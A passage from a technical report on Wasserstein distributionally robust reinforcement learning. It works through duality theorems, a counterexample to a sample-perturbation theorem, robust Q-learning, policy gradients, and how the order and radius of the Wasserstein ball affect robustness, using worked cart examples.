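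The right-hand side can never exceed the left. For any $\lambda \ge 0$ and any transport plan within the budget, the expected cost is at most $b$, so adding $\lambda$ times the expected cost minus $\lambda b$ to the expected value cannot raise it. The result is the average of $v(y)+\lambda c(x,y)$ over the plan, minus $\lambda b$. Replacing each destination $y$ with one that minimizes $v(y)+\lambda c(x,y)$ can only lower this result, so every $\lambda \ge 0$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case value. The hard part of the theorem is proving that the best of these bounds equals the worst-case value.

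Blanchet and Murthy assume that $v$ has a finite expectation under the nominal distribution and is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it takes the lower value wherever it jumps. The ground cost must be lower semicontinuous, zero when the state does not change, and positive otherwise. Their result covers a broad class of state spaces, including Euclidean space. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) later gave a simpler proof for general transport costs, which may be infinite for some moves.

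The noisy cart shows how the formula works. Its nominal position is 10.05 m with probability 0.8 and 10.10 m with probability 0.2. The positions 10.05, 10.10 and 10.25 m are worth 10, 9 and 2, and the order-1 radius is 0.045 m. Three prices give these bounds:

| Price per metre | Best response from 10.05 m | Best response from 10.10 m | Bound on the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | move to 10.25 m | move to 10.25 m | 6.35 |
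| 40 | stay, or move to 10.25 m | move to 10.25 m | 7.80 |
| 50 | stay | stay | 7.55 |

The highest bound, 7.80, is the worst-case value found earlier by ranking the moves. With a penalty of 30 per metre, the best responses would use 0.19 m of transport, far more than the budget of 0.045 m, and with a penalty of 50 they would use none. At 40, moving the cart at 10.05 m by 0.20 m lowers its value by 8 and incurs a penalty of 8, so the adversary is indifferent. It can therefore move just enough of that probability to use the budget exactly.

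The best multiplier, $\lambda^*$, is also the rate at which extra budget lowers the worst-case value. In this example, another millimetre of radius lowers it by 0.04. Blanchet and Murthy's optimality conditions imply that an optimal plan uses the whole budget if $\lambda^*$ is positive. They also imply that if $\lambda^*$ is zero, the budget already lets the adversary move all the probability to the worst states, so a larger budget would make no difference.

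The right-hand side is concave in $\lambda$, so a one-dimensional search finds its maximum. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* shows that the search can stop at a finite $\lambda$ when the values are bounded. For the cart, the bound at $\lambda=0$ is the lowest value, 2, and at any other $\lambda$ it is at most $9.8-0.045\lambda$, so the maximum cannot occur at a $\lambda$ above about 173. If the loss in value can grow faster than the ground cost, the right-hand side is minus infinity for every finite $\lambda$, and the worst-case value is minus infinity for every positive budget.

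Blanchet and Murthy also apply the theorem to the probability of landing in a given set, such as the region beyond the end of a track. Under a continuity condition, the worst-case probability equals the nominal probability of landing in the set or within a transport cost of $1/\lambda^*$ of it. Suppose the cart's next position is equally likely to be anywhere in the last metre of track, so its nominal chance of going over the edge is zero. With an order-1 radius of 5 mm, the adversary pushes the cart over the edge whenever it would have stopped within 10 cm of it. The worst-case probability of a fall is therefore 10 per cent, and the average distance moved is 0.1 × 5 cm, or 5 mm.

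### How far each next state moves

When the ground cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, $c(x,y)=\tfrac12\|y-x\|^2$, the inner problem has an approximate solution in closed form. The adversary minimises $v(y)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|y-x\|^2$. If $v$ is differentiable and the minimum lies inside the state space, the gradient of this sum is zero there:

$$\nabla v(y)+\lambda(y-x)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y-x=-\frac{\nabla v(y)}{\lambda}\approx-\frac{\nabla v(x)}{\lambda}.$$

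The last step replaces the gradient at the destination with the gradient at the starting point, which is accurate to first order when $\lambda$ is large and the move is short. The displacement is then the negative value gradient divided by $\lambda$.

The budget determines $\lambda$. The expected cost of these moves is $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla v(x)\|^2/(2\lambda^2)$. Setting it equal to $b=\varepsilon^2/2$, which corresponds to a Wasserstein radius $\varepsilon$ of order 2, gives

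$$\lambda\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\|\nabla v(x)\|^2}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the noiseless cart's nominal next state is 10.05 m and 1.10 m/s, and value falls by 30 per metre of position and by 40 per m/s of velocity. If the designer weights 1 m and 1 m/s equally, the gradient has length 50. A radius of 0.05 gives $\lambda = 1{,}000$, so the adversary adds 0.03 m and 0.04 m/s, which makes the next state 10.08 m and 1.14 m/s. The loss in value is 30 × 0.03 + 40 × 0.04 = 2.5, which is the gradient's length times the radius. A shift of the same length in any other direction would cause a smaller loss.

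When there are several possible next states, the same $\lambda$ applies to all of them, so the adversary moves those with the steepest slopes farthest. If two equally likely positions have slopes of 10 and 50 per metre and the radius is 5 cm, $\lambda$ is about 721, and the adversary moves them by about 1.4 and 6.9 cm.

The approximation uses only local information, and the gradient at 10.05 m cannot show whether there is a cliff at 10.25 m. It is safe if the gradient of $v$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance and $\lambda$ exceeds $M$. On a convex state space, the sum that the adversary minimises is then strictly convex, so it has only one minimum and no distant destination can give a lower sum than the nearby one. Smaller radii help, because they raise $\lambda$ wherever the value has a slope.

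### The theorem about moving samples

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) uses this duality to replace the search over kernels with a function that moves each sampled next state. The agent has to keep its expected discounted total of safety costs below a limit while it collects reward. At each state-action pair, the adversary therefore searches separately for the next-state distribution with the lowest future reward and the one with the highest future safety cost.

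Let $h(y)$ be the expected future safety cost from next state $y$, which we call the harm. Theorem 1 of the paper states that

$$\sup_{q:\ \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat p,q)\le b}\mathbb{E}_q[h]\;=\;\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\big[h(g(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\big[c(x,g(x))\big]\le b,$$

where $g$ ranges over all functions from states to states. The version for rewards has a minimum instead.

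If this is right, the agent can collect data in the ordinary environment, with no adversary in the simulator. After each recorded transition, the training code moves the next state by $g$ and uses the moved state only to compute the target for the value estimate. Queeney and colleagues train neural networks to produce these moves.

The theorem assumes that the value function for future reward is lower semicontinuous, that the value function for harm is upper semicontinuous, and that both have finite expectations under the nominal kernel. It also assumes that optimal transport plans exist, which a compact state space is enough to guarantee.

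Queeney and colleagues define the ground cost slightly more loosely than Blanchet and Murthy do, allowing it to be zero for a move between distinct points. They mention the option of a cost that is positive only for moves beyond a threshold, but the duality theorem they cite does not cover such a cost. The separate gap discussed below arises even when the ground cost is ordinary distance.

The proof uses duality for the full problem and compares the resulting dual with that of the restricted problem, in which the adversary can only choose a function $g$. Since $g$ can be any function, the adversary can pick its value at each nominal next state separately, so the maximum over functions becomes a maximum over destinations inside the expectation. This makes the two dual problems identical.

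It remains to show that some function attains their common value. The proof takes the optimal dual multiplier $\lambda^*$ and lets $g^*(x)$ be a point $y$ that maximises $h(y)-\lambda^* c(x,y)$. Blanchet and Murthy's optimality conditions then imply that $g^*$ satisfies the transport constraint, with equality if $\lambda^*$ is positive.

But those conditions apply to the optimal plan. If several destinations are equally good, the plan can divide the probability among them, while $g^*$ maps to only one, so its expected cost may be above or below the budget. Blanchet and Murthy describe an optimal plan as moving probability from $x$ to the maximiser or maximisers, and they obtain a function only if the maximiser is unique for almost every nominal next state.

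### A single point that has to split

The following counterexample was calculated for this report from the two papers' definitions. States lie in $[-1,1]$, the nominal next state is 0 with certainty, the harm is $h(s)=s^2$, the ground cost is distance, and the budget is 0.5. The state space is compact and the harm is continuous, so both assumptions hold.

A function can send the single nominal state to only one place, at most 0.5 away, so the greatest possible harm is $0.5^2=0.25$. A distribution can leave half the probability at 0 and move the other half to 1. The average distance is then 0.5, which is within the budget, and the expected harm is $0.5\times 1^2=0.5$. No distribution in the set gives a higher expected harm, because $s^2\le|s|$ on this interval and the average of $|s|$ cannot exceed the budget.

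The dual gives the right answer, 0.5. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the maximum of $y^2-\lambda|y|$ is at 0 or an endpoint, so the dual objective is $0.5\lambda+\max(0,1-\lambda)$, which is smallest at $\lambda=1$. For this $\lambda$, 0, 1 and −1 are all maximisers. A function that picks 0 causes no harm, and one that picks 1 uses twice the budget. The best function within the budget moves the state to 0.5 or −0.5, neither of which is a maximiser.

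Blanchet and Murthy's treatment of worst-case probabilities includes the missing randomization. When the nominal distribution has atoms (single states with positive probability), they move states exactly at the break-even cost with a probability chosen to use up the budget. If only the end points are harmful, their formula gives a probability of 0.5 for this example, as above.

The noisy cart has the same problem. Its worst distribution moves 0.075 of the probability from 10.05 m to 10.25 m and leaves the other 0.725 where it was. A function must move all 0.8 or none of it, and the remaining radius is too small to move it all. The most damaging function therefore moves only the 0.2 at 10.10 m, which lowers the expected value to 8.4, whereas the worst distribution lowers it to 7.8.

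For safety constraints, the gap can be much larger in relative terms. Suppose a noiseless cart will stop 10 cm from the edge and the order-1 radius is 5 mm. The full adversary can move 5 per cent of the probability over the edge. An adversary that must move the whole cart can shift it by only 5 mm, so the estimated chance of a fall is zero.

These errors always make the computed reward too high or the computed harm too low for the full uncertainty set. Every function within the budget defines a transport plan within the budget, so restricting the adversary to functions can only weaken it. The restriction causes no error if the designer knows that the real system is noiseless too, because the real kernel then moves the certain next state to another certain one. In the example on $[-1,1]$, the worst deterministic kernel does cause a harm of only 0.25.

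Suppose the nominal next state is deterministic, and let $H(t)$ be the greatest harm the adversary can cause by moving it to a single destination with transport cost at most $t$. An adversary that perturbs the next state with a function can cause harm $H(b)$. An adversary that chooses a distribution can mix destinations with transport costs below and above $b$, as long as the average is $b$, so the greatest harm it can cause is the value at $b$ of the lowest concave curve on or above $H$. The theorem holds exactly when these two values are equal.

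In the example, $H(t)=t^2$ curves upwards, and the concave curve above it is the straight line $t$. If the ground cost is half the squared distance, $H(t)=2t$ is itself a straight line, so the gap between the two curves disappears. Squaring the distance does not remove the gap at a cliff, where $H$ is a step. With an order-2 radius of 5 cm and an edge 10 cm away, the full adversary can push the cart over with probability 0.05²/0.10², or 25 per cent, while an adversary restricted to a function cannot push it over.

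The theorem also holds if the nominal distribution has no atoms. If the nominal state in the example is spread evenly over the interval from −0.001 to 0.001, a function can send all the positive states to 1 and leave the negative ones unchanged. This moves the state by just under 0.5 on average and causes a harm of about 0.5. However, the function jumps from almost 0 to 1 at the origin, so a neural network with smooth outputs may have trouble representing it.

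Another fix is to make the moves random. If $g$ takes a random variable as a second input, it can send the same next state to different destinations, and with enough randomness it can reproduce any transport plan. The equality then follows directly from the definition of the uncertainty set.

The gap is small when the nominal distribution has many small atoms. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* notes, citing Gao and Kleywegt, that worst-case distributions split at most one atom. Moving all of that atom to the destination with the lower transport cost keeps the plan within budget. With 100 equally likely samples, this move changes the expected value by at most 1 per cent of the difference between the best and worst values. A noiseless simulator is the least favourable case because a single atom carries all the probability.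 All five tasks in Queeney and colleagues' experiments have deterministic dynamics, but the experiments use a quadratic ground cost, which narrows or closes the gap when the value is smooth.

### Robust Q-learning

A learning algorithm can use the dual value without ever choosing a destination. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, do this for finitely many states and actions. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each transition, it moves the entry for that state and action a little towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the robust version, one update at $(s,a)$ has these steps:

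1. For every possible next state $y$, compute $f(y)$, the reward for landing there plus $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(y,a')$.
2. Find the price $\lambda$ that maximises the dual formula with $f$ in place of $v$, taking the expectation under the nominal kernel.
3. Draw a next state $x$ from the nominal kernel and compute the target $\min_y\{f(y)+\lambda c(x,y)\}-\lambda\varepsilon^p$.
4. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target by a fraction that shrinks as the number of visits to $(s,a)$ grows.

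For the noisy cart with an immediate reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the three values of $f$ are 10, 9.1 and 2.8, and the optimal multiplier is 36 per metre. The target is 8.38 if the sample is 10.05 m and 6.58 if it is 10.10 m. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 8.02, which matches the score from the robust Bellman operator. The tie at 10.05 m does not affect the target, because the update uses only the minimum value, which both destinations attain.

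The multiplier in step 2 has to be chosen using the expectation over nominal next states. Choosing the best multiplier for each sample separately would give each nominal next state its own budget of 0.045 m, so the adversary could not use more of the total budget where it does more damage. The expected next-state value would then be 7.94 instead of 7.8. The algorithm therefore needs the nominal kernel, or a good estimate of it, as well as samples. It also has to compare all possible destinations, which is feasible for a short list of states but not for a cart with continuous position and velocity.

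Neufeld and Sester prove that the table converges to the optimal robust values with probability 1, provided that the step sizes for each state-action pair add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. These conditions require the agent to keep visiting every pair.

A state may also contain a record of the past, such as the last five returns of a stock. Only the newest entry of the next state is then uncertain, because the older ones are copies of what the agent has already seen. Giving an infinite ground cost to any change in the older entries prevents the adversary from altering them. A designer could do the same for any coordinate of a physical system's next state that follows exactly from the current state.

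Their simplest experiment is a betting game. The state is the number of heads in a throw of ten coins, and the agent bets one dollar that the next throw will show more heads, or fewer, or does not play. A tie loses. Training assumes fair coins, with $\gamma=0.45$ and order 1. Neufeld and Sester calculate that changing the probability of heads from 0.5 to $p$ moves the distribution by $10\,|p-0.5|$, so a radius of 1 covers coins with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Over 100,000 rounds, the policies earned the following amounts in dollars:

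| Probability of heads | Ordinary Q-learning | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |

The robust policies do better than the ordinary policy when the coins are badly biased. But choosing a radius to cover a particular bias makes the policy far too cautious at that bias. A radius of 1 is just large enough to cover a probability of 0.4, where the ordinary policy earned five times as much as the robust one. A radius of 2 covers 0.3, and the resulting policy never plays, although the policy with a radius of 0.5 earned 16,491 dollars at that probability.

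The adversary can choose a distribution that no set of ten identical, independent coins would produce. If the coins are fair, a bet on more heads after a throw with 2 heads wins about 95 per cent of the time. Within a ball of radius 1, the adversary can move 48 per cent of the total probability from 3, 4 and 5 heads to exactly 2. The bet then loses more often than it wins, and the agent trained with that radius declines it.

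The other two experiments are weaker evidence. On an inventory problem from an earlier paper on KL uncertainty, the Wasserstein policy had lower costs than the KL policy in all but two of the test settings, but this comparison used only one Wasserstein radius and one KL radius on a single problem.

In the stock experiment, the agent learned from Apple's daily returns from 2010 to September 2018 and predicted which of four classes the next return would fall into. It was right 28.72 per cent of the time in the following months, against 23.40 per cent for ordinary Q-learning. These percentages match 27 and 22 correct predictions out of 94, a difference that could easily be luck. Random guessing would get between 23 and 24 right on average.

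### Policy gradients

Tables do not work for large state spaces, so policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. When an adversary chooses the kernel, changing $\theta$ changes the values of later states, which can change the worst kernel. Differentiating the return directly would therefore require the derivative of the adversary's choice, which may not exist.

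*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* avoids this derivative. It considers a fixed number of steps, and its results for continuous problems assume compact state and action spaces and a nominal kernel that varies continuously with state and action. Let $V_t$ be the robust value at step $t$ under the current policy, and $G_t(s,a)$ the robust score of an action, including its worst-case future. If the best price is unique and each nominal next state $x$ has a unique worst destination $y^*(x)$, then, under the paper's stability conditions,

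$$\nabla_\theta V_t(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[G_t(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\big[\nabla_\theta V_{t+1}(y^*(x))\big]\Big].$$

The term with the logarithm accounts for the change in action probabilities. The other term passes back the next step's gradient, evaluated at the displaced next state. The derivatives of $y^*$ and $\lambda^*$ do not appear because both are optimal, so small changes in them have no first-order effect on the value. Unrolled over all steps, the formula is the ordinary policy gradient in an environment whose kernel is fixed at the current worst case.

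When the worst distribution is not unique, the gradient may not exist. In the example on $[-1,1]$, suppose the value of the next state is $v(s)=-s^2+\theta s$, where $\theta$ is a policy parameter. The adversary leaves half the probability at 0 and moves the other half to the endpoint with the lower value, so the robust value is $-0.5-0.5|\theta|$. This function has a kink at $\theta=0$, where its slope changes from 0.5 to −0.5.

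For such cases, the paper's formula averages the derivative of the next-state value over each worst distribution. The smallest average is the slope to the right, and the largest is the slope to the left. In the example, the derivative of $v$ with respect to $\theta$ is the next state $s$. At $\theta=0$ the adversary can divide the moved half in any way between 1 and −1, so the average ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, which matches the two slopes.

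For finite state and action spaces, these one-sided formulas need no extra stability condition, and linear programming finds all the worst distributions. The paper builds an exact ascent method on the formulas and proves that the return improves monotonically. The method approaches points where no small change in $\theta$ gives a first-order improvement, but the policies at these points need not be the best overall.

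In continuous spaces, the formula based on prices and destinations requires a stronger stability condition. It fails when, with positive probability, the nominal next state has tied destinations at which the value changes differently with $\theta$, as in the example above.

On finite-state benchmarks, the method closely recovered the policies from exact robust dynamic programming, and its accuracy depended on keeping the term that carries the gradient back from later steps. These tests mainly confirm that the method computes the robust policy correctly on problems small enough to solve exactly. The paper also includes a continuous-control example with function approximation.

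## Average budgets, hard limits and the choice of radius

All of these methods take the order and the radius as given. For every finite order, a radius of 5 cm limits only an average of the cart's distance from where the simulator puts it, so the adversary can move a small part of the probability much farther.

### Probability against distance

A Wasserstein ball of order $p$ and radius $\varepsilon$ limits the average of (distance moved)$^p$ to $\varepsilon^p$. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) describes this ball as a set of random displacements. The adversary adds a random vector $Z$ to the next state, subject only to $\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^p\le\varepsilon^p$.

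If the adversary moves a fraction $m$ of the probability by a distance $D$ and leaves the rest alone, the average is $mD^p$, so the farthest it can go is

$$D=\frac{\varepsilon}{m^{1/p}}.$$

With a radius of 0.05 m, the formula gives these distances:

| Probability moved | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 25% | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.07 m | 0.05 m |
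| 1% | 5 m | 0.50 m | 0.16 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.01% | 500 m | 5 m | 0.50 m | 0.05 m |

The Wasserstein distance of infinite order is the longest distance that any probability mass moves under the transport plan that minimizes that distance. Infinite order is the only order for which the radius limits how far every piece of mass can move.

The budget also renews at every step. The cart's simulator takes 20 steps per second, so if an order-1 adversary has a 1 per cent chance of throwing the cart 5 m at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 18 per cent within one second and 63 per cent within five. Under order 2, the chance within five seconds is 1 per cent.

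An order-1 ball limits only the average displacement, so it can include kernels that occasionally move a cart by 5 m in a twentieth of a second. No error in friction or mass does this, so using this ball means guarding against many kernels that nobody expects to meet. An order-1 ball suits systems with rare, large disturbances, such as a cart whose wheels occasionally lose grip. A high order better describes the error of a simulator that is always slightly wrong.

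### How the balls nest

The $p$-th root of the average of (distance)$^p$ never falls as $p$ rises. Hence $W_1\le W_2\le\dots\le W_\infty$, and at a fixed radius each ball contains all the balls of higher order. The perturbed distribution from the first section is 0.045 m from the nominal one in $W_1$, 0.072 m in $W_2$ and 0.15 m in $W_\infty$. The $W_\infty$ distance is this large because the probability that ends at 10.25 m has to come from 10.10 m or farther away.

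On a bounded state space there is also a containment in the other direction. If no two states are more than $D$ apart, then $d^p\le D^{p-1}d$, and so

$$W_p\le D^{\,1-1/p}\,W_1^{1/p}.$$

On a 10 m track, an order-1 ball of radius 0.05 m therefore fits inside an order-2 ball of radius 0.71 m. No such bound exists for infinite order, because moving a tiny amount of probability across the whole track produces an order-1 distance close to zero but an infinite-order distance of the full 10 m.

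### The loss for a small radius

For a short move $Z$, the value of the next state changes by about $\nabla v(x)\cdot Z$. Hölder's inequality bounds the expected loss by the product of two averages, one for the slopes and one for the displacements. The displacements contribute at most $\varepsilon$, which leaves

$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\|\nabla v(x)\|^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

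The bound is tight when the adversary moves each next state in the direction of steepest descent, by a distance proportional to $\|\nabla v(x)\|^{1/(p-1)}$. The higher the order, the more evenly it has to spread the displacement. Consider again the two equally likely positions where value falls by 10 and 50 per metre, with a radius of 5 cm, and suppose that these rates hold over the distances moved:

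| Order | Move where the slope is 10 | Move where the slope is 50 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 10 cm | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 cm | 6.9 cm | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 cm | 5.8 cm | 1.6 |
| Infinite | 5 cm | 5 cm | 1.5 |

If the next state is certain and value falls at a constant rate with distance from it, the order of the Wasserstein distance makes no difference, because the adversary can do no better than move all the probability mass by $\varepsilon$.

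Bartl and colleagues prove the formula for orders $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. They require a continuous gradient that grows no faster than the distance to the power $p-1$, and a nominal distribution with no probability on the boundary of the state space. They also find that, for a very small radius, the decision that is optimal without an adversary achieves the best worst-case value to first order. If several decisions tie, the one with the smallest slope term is best.

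Order 1 needs separate treatment because the adversary can move probability far from the nominal state, where the local gradient does not predict the harm. In the example on $[-1,1]$ with harm $s^2$ and nominal state 0, the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no first-order harm. With a radius of 0.01, an adversary of order 2 or above causes a harm of 0.0001. The order-1 adversary moves 1 per cent of the probability to an endpoint and causes a harm of 0.01, a hundred times as much.

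*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) gives bounds that hold at any radius. For order 1, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constant, the steepest average slope between any two states. For order 2, the loss differs from the first-order formula by at most $M\varepsilon^2$, where $M$ is the maximum change in the gradient per unit of distance. If the gradient changes by at most 100 per metre and the radius is 5 cm, the formula's error is at most 0.25. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the first-order formula to higher powers of the radius.

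The loss can also grow faster than the radius. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst-case loss is a concave function of the limit on the transport cost, so doubling that limit at most doubles the loss. But the limit is $\varepsilon^p$, so doubling an order-2 radius quadruples the limit. For a cart stopping 10 cm from an edge, an order-2 radius of 2 cm allows a 4 per cent chance of a fall, and a radius of 4 cm allows 16 per cent.

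### An actor-critic method from 2020

Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, placed a Wasserstein ball of order $p$ at every state-action pair and trained neural networks against it. They minimise cost instead of maximising reward. Their ground cost is $d^p/p$, and their budget is $\delta=\varepsilon^p/p$.

They first state that the optimal worst-case cost rises with the budget at the rate $\gamma\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal dual multiplier. The sign is right, but the formula includes only the effect of the extra budget in the current step. A larger budget also raises the cost-to-go from the next state, so differentiating the Bellman equation in full adds $\gamma$ times the same derivative at that state. If $\lambda^*$ is equal in all states, the total is $\gamma\lambda^*/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times their rate when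 $\gamma=0.99$.

Their result on the order is less useful. They conclude that a higher order gives a lower worst-case cost when the ball is very large, and that a lower order does when it is very small. But they vary $p$ while holding $\delta$ fixed, which also changes the radius. For example, an order-2 radius of 5 cm corresponds to $\delta=0.00125$ in metres, and raising the order to 4 at that $\delta$ increases the radius to 27 cm. In centimetres, the same radius corresponds to $\delta=12.5$, and raising the order to 4 shrinks it to 2.7 cm. So whether a higher order helps at fixed $\delta$ depends on the unit of length. If the designer fixes the radius instead, a higher order never raises the worst-case cost, because the higher-order ball lies inside the lower-order one.

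The algorithm, Wasserstein Robust Advantage Actor-Critic, has a critic network that estimates the future cost and an actor network that chooses actions. After each transition, the training code moves the recorded next state by gradient ascent on the estimated cost minus $\lambda$ times the ground cost of the move. The moved state, together with the terms containing $\lambda$ in the dual formula, gives the target for the critic. The actor's update also uses the difference between this target and the critic's estimate, which shows whether the action was better or worse than expected. A slower update adjusts $\lambda$ so that the average ground cost of the moves approaches $\delta$.

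The printed method has two sign errors. The pseudocode raises $\lambda$ when the adversary has budget left over, but minimising over $\lambda$ requires lowering it. An optional formula that replaces the gradient steps subtracts the cost gradient from the next state, which would move the state towards lower cost instead of higher.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. They used order 2 and $\delta=3$, which corresponds to a radius of about 2.45 in the task's mixed units of position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. Under the task's usual equations, one push from rest changes the state by about 0.35 in those units, so the radius is several times what the adversary needs to undo a push.

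After training in the default environment, each policy was run 100 times with other forces and pole masses. As the force rose from its default of 10 towards 100, the robust policy kept the pole up for longer than ordinary advantage actor-critic, though the two did equally well for small changes. Both policies failed abruptly once the pole's mass, 0.1 by default, passed 1.25. The paper gives these results only as curves, for one task, one radius and one non-robust baseline. It leaves the effect of the radius to future work.

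Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study the long-run average reward of a fixed policy with finitely many states and a Wasserstein ball of any finite order at each state-action pair. They prove that the robust Bellman operator still shrinks the spread between the largest and smallest errors, although without discounting it no longer shrinks the largest error at every update. They also prove that estimating the worst-case average reward to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

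The proof requires that the agent can reach every state from every other under each kernel in the uncertainty set. This limits the radius, because an adversary that can completely cancel a single move can trap the agent in one state.

The gradient formulas in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* now support an actor-critic method for Hou and colleagues' setting, where every pair has the same radius. The paper also lists two intermediate steps for Wasserstein sets, first-order optimisation methods from 2021 and faster Bellman updates from 2023.

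### State-conservative policy optimisation

Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, replaced the average budget with a hard limit. They start from the dual formula for a Wasserstein ball and apply it to one sampled next state at a time. If the value function and the ground cost are both convex, the formula then reduces to the lowest value within a fixed distance of that sample. They drop the convexity assumption and adopt the result as a new objective, with the update

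$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\Big[\min_{\|y-x\|\le\varepsilon}v(y)\Big].$$

Kuang and colleagues say that this update matches the Wasserstein problem when transitions are deterministic. Their appendix adds that a random transition can be close to a deterministic one in Wasserstein distance and still send a small probability far away. For a ball of finite order, the match therefore requires the perturbed kernels to be deterministic too, as the earlier example of the split point mass illustrates. In a ball of infinite order, the adversary can only move each possible next state by at most $\varepsilon$, so the update is exactly the ball's robust Bellman operator, whether or not the transitions are random.

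The algorithm avoids searching the ball. It measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so each coordinate can shift by $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others. If the value is roughly linear over such a short distance, the minimum is

$$v(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla v(x)\|_1 ,$$

where the 1-norm adds up the absolute slopes in all coordinates. For the cart whose value falls by 30 per metre and 40 per m/s, $\varepsilon=0.05$ gives a loss of 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, against 2.5 for a Euclidean ball of the same radius. The adversary now shifts both coordinates by the full 0.05, a Euclidean distance of 0.07. In a state with 17 coordinates, the corner of the box is more than four times as far away as the side.

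State-conservative policy optimisation subtracts this penalty from both the critic's target and the actor's objective. Kuang and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic and trained policies on four simulated tasks: a double pendulum on a cart and the robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They first rescaled every coordinate by its standard deviation in an earlier training run. They chose $\varepsilon=0.005$ by a search on Hopper and used it for all four tasks, so the adversary can shift each coordinate by up to half a per cent of its standard deviation.

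The experiments used five random training seeds per task, then changed the mass or friction of the simulated bodies and averaged returns over 160 episodes for each setting. The method kept higher returns than plain soft actor-critic as the changes grew, and matched it in the unchanged environment. On most tasks it also beat the probabilistic action attack of Tessler and colleagues, which lowered returns in the unchanged environment on several tasks. The penalty added about 32 per cent to training time. On Hopper, for example, 1,000 steps took 22.8 seconds instead of 17.3.

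Values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.005 worked about equally well, but 0.01 produced worse policies. Kuang and colleagues suggest starting the search at a value that makes the penalty about 0.5 per cent of the original objective.

They also compared the method with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters at random during training. Policies trained with random masses did badly when the friction changed, and those trained with random friction did badly when the masses changed, while the state-conservative policies coped with both changes. That supports the claim that a limit on the next state covers errors the designer did not list. However, each baseline randomised only one parameter, and a baseline that randomised both would have been a harder test. The returns appear only as plots, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

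Later methods, including Queeney and colleagues' and the 2026 policy-gradient method, have mostly gone back to average budgets.

### One budget for many state-action pairs

So far each state-action pair has had a budget of its own, and the averaging has taken place only over the possible next states at that pair. A designer can also average over the pairs themselves:

$$\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\,W_p\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

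where the weights $w(s,a)$ add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues name Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, a method from 2019, as an example of such an expected constraint.

This constraint lets the adversary concentrate its budget on the states where it can do the most damage. If a state-action pair has a weight of 1 per cent and the adversary leaves all other pairs unchanged, it can move all of the next-state probability at that pair by $100\varepsilon$, which is 5 m for $\varepsilon=0.05$ m. With a distance of order 1, which also averages over the next-state probability, it could instead move 1 per cent of that probability by 500 m.

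The weights therefore matter as much as the radius. If they are the frequencies with which the training policy visits each state-action pair, then all pairs at a state it never visits have weight zero, and the adversary can change the kernel there without limit. The agent may have to recover from such states after a disturbance.

A shared budget also breaks rectangularity, so the robust Bellman operator no longer gives the right answer.

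Grand-Clément's notes cover some exceptions that are easier to handle, such as the "lightning does not strike twice" set, in which the adversary can change the kernel at only a limited number of states. If the budget instead applies to a single run, the designer can add the remaining budget to the state, and dynamic programming works again with one more coordinate.

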